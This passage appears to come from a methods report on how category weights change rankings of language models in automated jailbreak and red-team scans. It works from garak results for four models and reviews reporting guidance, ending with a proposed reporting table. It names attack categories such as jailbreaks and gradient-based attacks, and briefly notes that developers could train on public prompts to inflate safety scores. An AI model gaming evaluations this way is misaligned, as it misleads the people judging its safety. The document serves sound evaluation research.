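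On the edge from the context corner to the jailbreak corner, only those two categories have any weight. The models tie there when jailbreaks have a weight of 10/(10 + 16), so the cut is 38.5% of the way along the edge. It is 10/(10 + 14), or 41.7%, of the way along the gradient edge, and 10/(10 + 19.2), or 34.2%, of the way along the code edge. The volume of the cut-off corner, as a share of the tetrahedron, is the product of these three fractions:

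10/26 × 10/24 × 10/29.2 = 1/(2.6 × 2.4 × 2.92) ≈ 5.5%.

If all weightings are equally likely, GPT-4o beats LLaMA in 5.5% of them, even though it is ahead on the pooled average. The same reasoning works for any number of categories when a model is better in only one. If it is better there by b points and worse by a(j) points in each other category j, the share of weightings in which it wins is the product of b/(b + a(j)) over those other categories.

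When each model is better in several categories, let d(i) be model A's failure rate minus model B's in category i. The share of weightings that favour A is then

Σ Π d(i)/(d(i) − d(j)),

where the sum runs over the categories in which A is better and the product over every other category j. This formula needs all the gaps to be different, and rounding errors can ruin it when two gaps are almost equal.

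The table gives the results for all six pairs. It lists first the model that most weightings favour.

| Pair | Categories where the first model is better | Leader, pooled | Leader, equal categories | Weightings favouring the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA over Command R | 4 of 4 | LLaMA | LLaMA | 100% |
| LLaMA over Mistral Small | 4 of 4 | LLaMA | LLaMA | 100% |
| GPT-4o over Mistral Small | 4 of 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 100% |
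| GPT-4o over Command R | 3 of 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 99.7% |
| LLaMA over GPT-4o | 3 of 4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA | 94.5% |
| Command R over Mistral Small | 3 of 4 | Mistral Small | Mistral Small | 54.4% |

Checking that the two averages agree isn't enough, as the last row shows. Both averages put Mistral Small ahead of Command R, but slightly more than half of all weightings put Command R ahead, so a careful report would leave that pair unranked.

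Dominance can depend on a single prompt. GPT-4o has a 50% failure rate on gradient-based attacks and Mistral Small has 51%, a gap of less than one prompt out of 41. If GPT-4o had failed on one more prompt, it would no longer dominate, but it would still lead in 99.8% of weightings. The problem gets worse with small leaf categories. If two models have true failure rates of 20% and 30%, the better model will look worse in about a fifth of leaves with 18 independent prompts each. In a taxonomy with hundreds of leaves, almost no model will dominate another, so it makes more sense to test dominance on a few broad categories.

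### Larger cases

With many models or categories, simulation is easier than the formula:

1. For each category, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and take −ln(u).
2. Divide each result by their total, so that the weights add up to 1. This makes every weighting equally likely.
3. Score all the models with these weights and record their order.
4. Repeat 10,000 times.
5. Report how often each model beats each other model, and the range of ranks each one reaches.

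For a share near 5.5%, 10,000 draws give a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Resampling the templates in each draw also includes sampling error. An analyst can also exclude weightings that nobody would defend. If every category must have at least 10% weight, GPT-4o beats LLaMA in only 0.2% of cases, and with a minimum of 13% it never does.

### What the share leaves out

LLaMA leads under 94.5% of possible weightings, but that isn't the probability that it is safer, because the figure counts every weighting as equally plausible, even one that gives gradient-based attacks 90% of the score. The tipping point is more useful to a buyer. GPT-4o can lead only if context and continuation has more than 58% of the weight, and it always leads above 66%. A buyer who knows what attacks to expect can compare them with those thresholds.

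The share is meant to show the taxonomy's influence, but it also depends on how the designer drew the categories. If we split context and continuation into parts with the same failure rates and again treat every weighting of the resulting categories as equally likely, GPT-4o's share rises from 5.5% to 16% with two parts, 41% with four and 53% with five. Drawing weights for the original four categories first, then dividing each category's weight among its parts, keeps the share at 5.5%, but that figure still depends on the choice of those four categories.

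Very fine taxonomies cause another problem. Over all weightings of K categories, the gap between two models averages out to the equal-category gap, with a standard deviation of

s/√(K + 1),

where s is the standard deviation of the gaps in the individual categories. If s is 20 points and there are 314 categories, the overall gap varies by only about 1.1 points. A lead of 3 points would then survive nearly every draw, but only because random weights on 314 categories rarely give any subject much more or less than its equal-weight share. Drawing the weights at a level with five or ten categories makes the test harder to pass.

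Judge error can matter more than any of this. If LLaMA's true rate on context and continuation were lower by the judge's full error margin of 15.4 points, LLaMA would dominate GPT-4o. If the rate were 15.4 points higher and nothing else changed, GPT-4o's share would rise to about 23%.

### What existing guidance asks for

The closest precedent for this kind of test comes from economics, in a 2008 handbook on composite indicators from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook is for people who rank countries by combining statistics. It recommends that they justify their weights and check for correlated indicators that count the same thing twice. It also recommends varying the indicators, scaling, weights and formula, and showing how far each country's rank moves. Because it was written for national statistics, it doesn't cover judges or repeated attacks.

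CVSS version 4.0 names each score after the groups of metrics it uses. CVSS-B uses only the base metrics, CVSS-BT adds information about current threats, CVSS-BE adds information about the user's own environment, and CVSS-BTE includes both. FIRST also requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the metric values used to calculate it. A safety score's name could similarly include its weighting, as in "garak ASR, four categories, equal weights". garak's checksum has a similar purpose, but readers can only use it to see that two configurations differ, not how.

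Guidance on AI evaluation concentrates on problems other than category weights. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes further practices, including reporting item-level results alongside aggregates, releasing transcripts, and qualifying claims. These would give readers much of what they need to recompute a score, but neither NIST's announcement nor the Princeton comment mentions the weights. The Princeton comment also recommends that the final version add worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity, since an average can hide rare but disastrous outcomes.

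The draft still seems to have no final version. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union, built on it in guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and judges for the models they compare. They should also measure the components of a concept separately and check automated judges against people on a representative sample. The guidance excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't apply directly to scanner rankings. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to state an evaluation's purpose and document its metrics, datasets and protocols. A thorough answer could include the weights,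 though ISED's summary doesn't list them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard with a checklist for how developers report their evaluations. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which are mainly used to judge whether a single model is dangerous, so rules for ranking several models matter less there.

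Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* rates the benchmarks themselves, using a list of 57 ways they can fail and 196 ways to reduce the risk. It ranks 26 benchmarks by the mean of seven items, on a scale where 1 is the most reliable. The best scores 0.71 and the worst 0.12, but third, fourth and fifth place are within 0.014 of each other. Because BenchRisk is also an equal-weight composite, its ranking needs the same sensitivity test as the benchmarks it rates.

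### How far people follow such advice

Benchmark authors often leave out basic information. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or entirely on the share of pass-or-fail outcomes, typically without confidence intervals. Only 72 included a statement of which risks they didn't cover. Yu and colleagues also object to calling these shares probabilities and suggest "observed frequency" instead.

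There is less evidence about AI companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM and found gaps in all of them. The comparison covers only one subject in 2025, and reporting on chemical and biological risks is probably better than average because companies take those risks so seriously.

Regulation hasn't filled the gap. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols. But it leaves them considerable freedom to choose the prompts, judges and thresholds behind the final claim. A company can therefore evaluate its model as required and still choose the score that makes it look best.

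### Objections to heavy reporting

Reports take time, and outside evaluators often have small budgets. The International Network acknowledges this, and says it remains an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. But most of the norms above require little extra work, because a scanner already logs its counts and verdicts, and a computer can run 10,000 random weightings in seconds.

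Checking the judge takes the most work. If a judge is right about 90% of the time, estimating its accuracy to within 10 points (with 95% confidence) takes about 35 labelled responses. Doing that for each of four models in each of four categories takes about 550 labels, roughly half of what Brokman and colleagues produced. Doing it for 22 models on all 314 leaves of AIR-Bench would take about 240,000. Evaluators can reasonably check judges on broad categories and report that the leaf rates are less certain.

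Some readers need a single score. A manager screening 40 models won't read 40 tables, and if a company refuses to publish a headline score, a journalist may calculate a worse one. Reports should therefore give one score, state its weighting, and put the table underneath. If the order of two models depends on the weights, the report can give both scores and call the models unranked.

Developers could train on published prompts, which would make their models look safer without making them safer in general. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private for this reason. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST is taking the same approach in a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. The programme starts with image analysis, not safety. The Princeton researchers, however, consider transcripts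 a prerequisite for evaluating the safety of agents. By reading transcripts, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common failure on a customer-service test, which the final scores didn't show.

The conflict between transparency and keeping prompts secret is easier to resolve for taxonomy problems, because readers can recompute every score in this section without seeing the prompts. An evaluator can publish counts, labels and code numbers, show a few sample prompts per category, and let auditors inspect the rest. Garak's standard prompts can't be kept secret because they are already public.

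Leaf results could also show attackers where a model is weakest, which is a good reason to give the developer time to fix a serious flaw before publication. This risk is a weaker reason to withhold broad category rates, since attackers can run a public scanner themselves.

### A minimum table

A short report can meet most of these norms with one table and a few lines of notes. The table below does this for the 2024 garak results. The last column gives the largest judge error margin among the four models, in percentage points.

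| Category | Prompts | Pooled weight | Equal weight | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-4o | Mistral Small | Command R | Judge margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 802 | 20.3% | 25% | 39.0% | 55.0% | 59.0% | 73.0% | 17.2 |
| Gradient-based | 41 | 1.0% | 25% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% | Unclear |
| Context and continuation | 2,852 | 72.3% | 25% | 21.0% | 11.0% | 25.0% | 23.0% | 26.4 |
| Code generation | 252 | 6.4% | 25% | 45.8% | 65.0% | 82.4% | 74.3% | 18.3 |
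| Pooled average | 3,947 | 100% | | 26.4% | 23.8% | 35.8% | 36.7% | |
| Equal-category average | | | 100% | 35.5% | 45.3% | 54.4% | 54.6% | |

The notes would read:

- **Tool:** garak 0.9.0.14.post1, run in the second half of 2024 with its own judges, which mostly search for particular strings.
- **Scheme:** four categories that Brokman and colleagues drew up so that they could compare scanners. The main text of their paper mentions no plan for ranking models that they fixed in advance.
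- **Not covered:** attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation.
- **Sampling error:** standard errors of 0.6 to 0.7 points for the pooled averages and 2.1 for the equal-category averages, if every prompt is independent. The real errors are larger, because many prompts are similar.
- **Missing counts:** the paper gives rates but not numbers of failures. A rate of 36% on 41 prompts would mean 14.8 failures, so readers can't tell how many responses the rate is based on.
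- **Orders that hold under any weights:** LLaMA ahead of Mistral Small and Command R, and GPT-4o ahead of Mistral Small. These orders apply to the measured rates, and some of the gaps are smaller than the judge's margin of error.
- **Orders that depend on the weights:** GPT-4o leads Command R unless gradient-based attacks have more than 82% of the weight. LLaMA leads GPT-4o unless context and continuation has more than 58%. Command R and Mistral Small are unranked.
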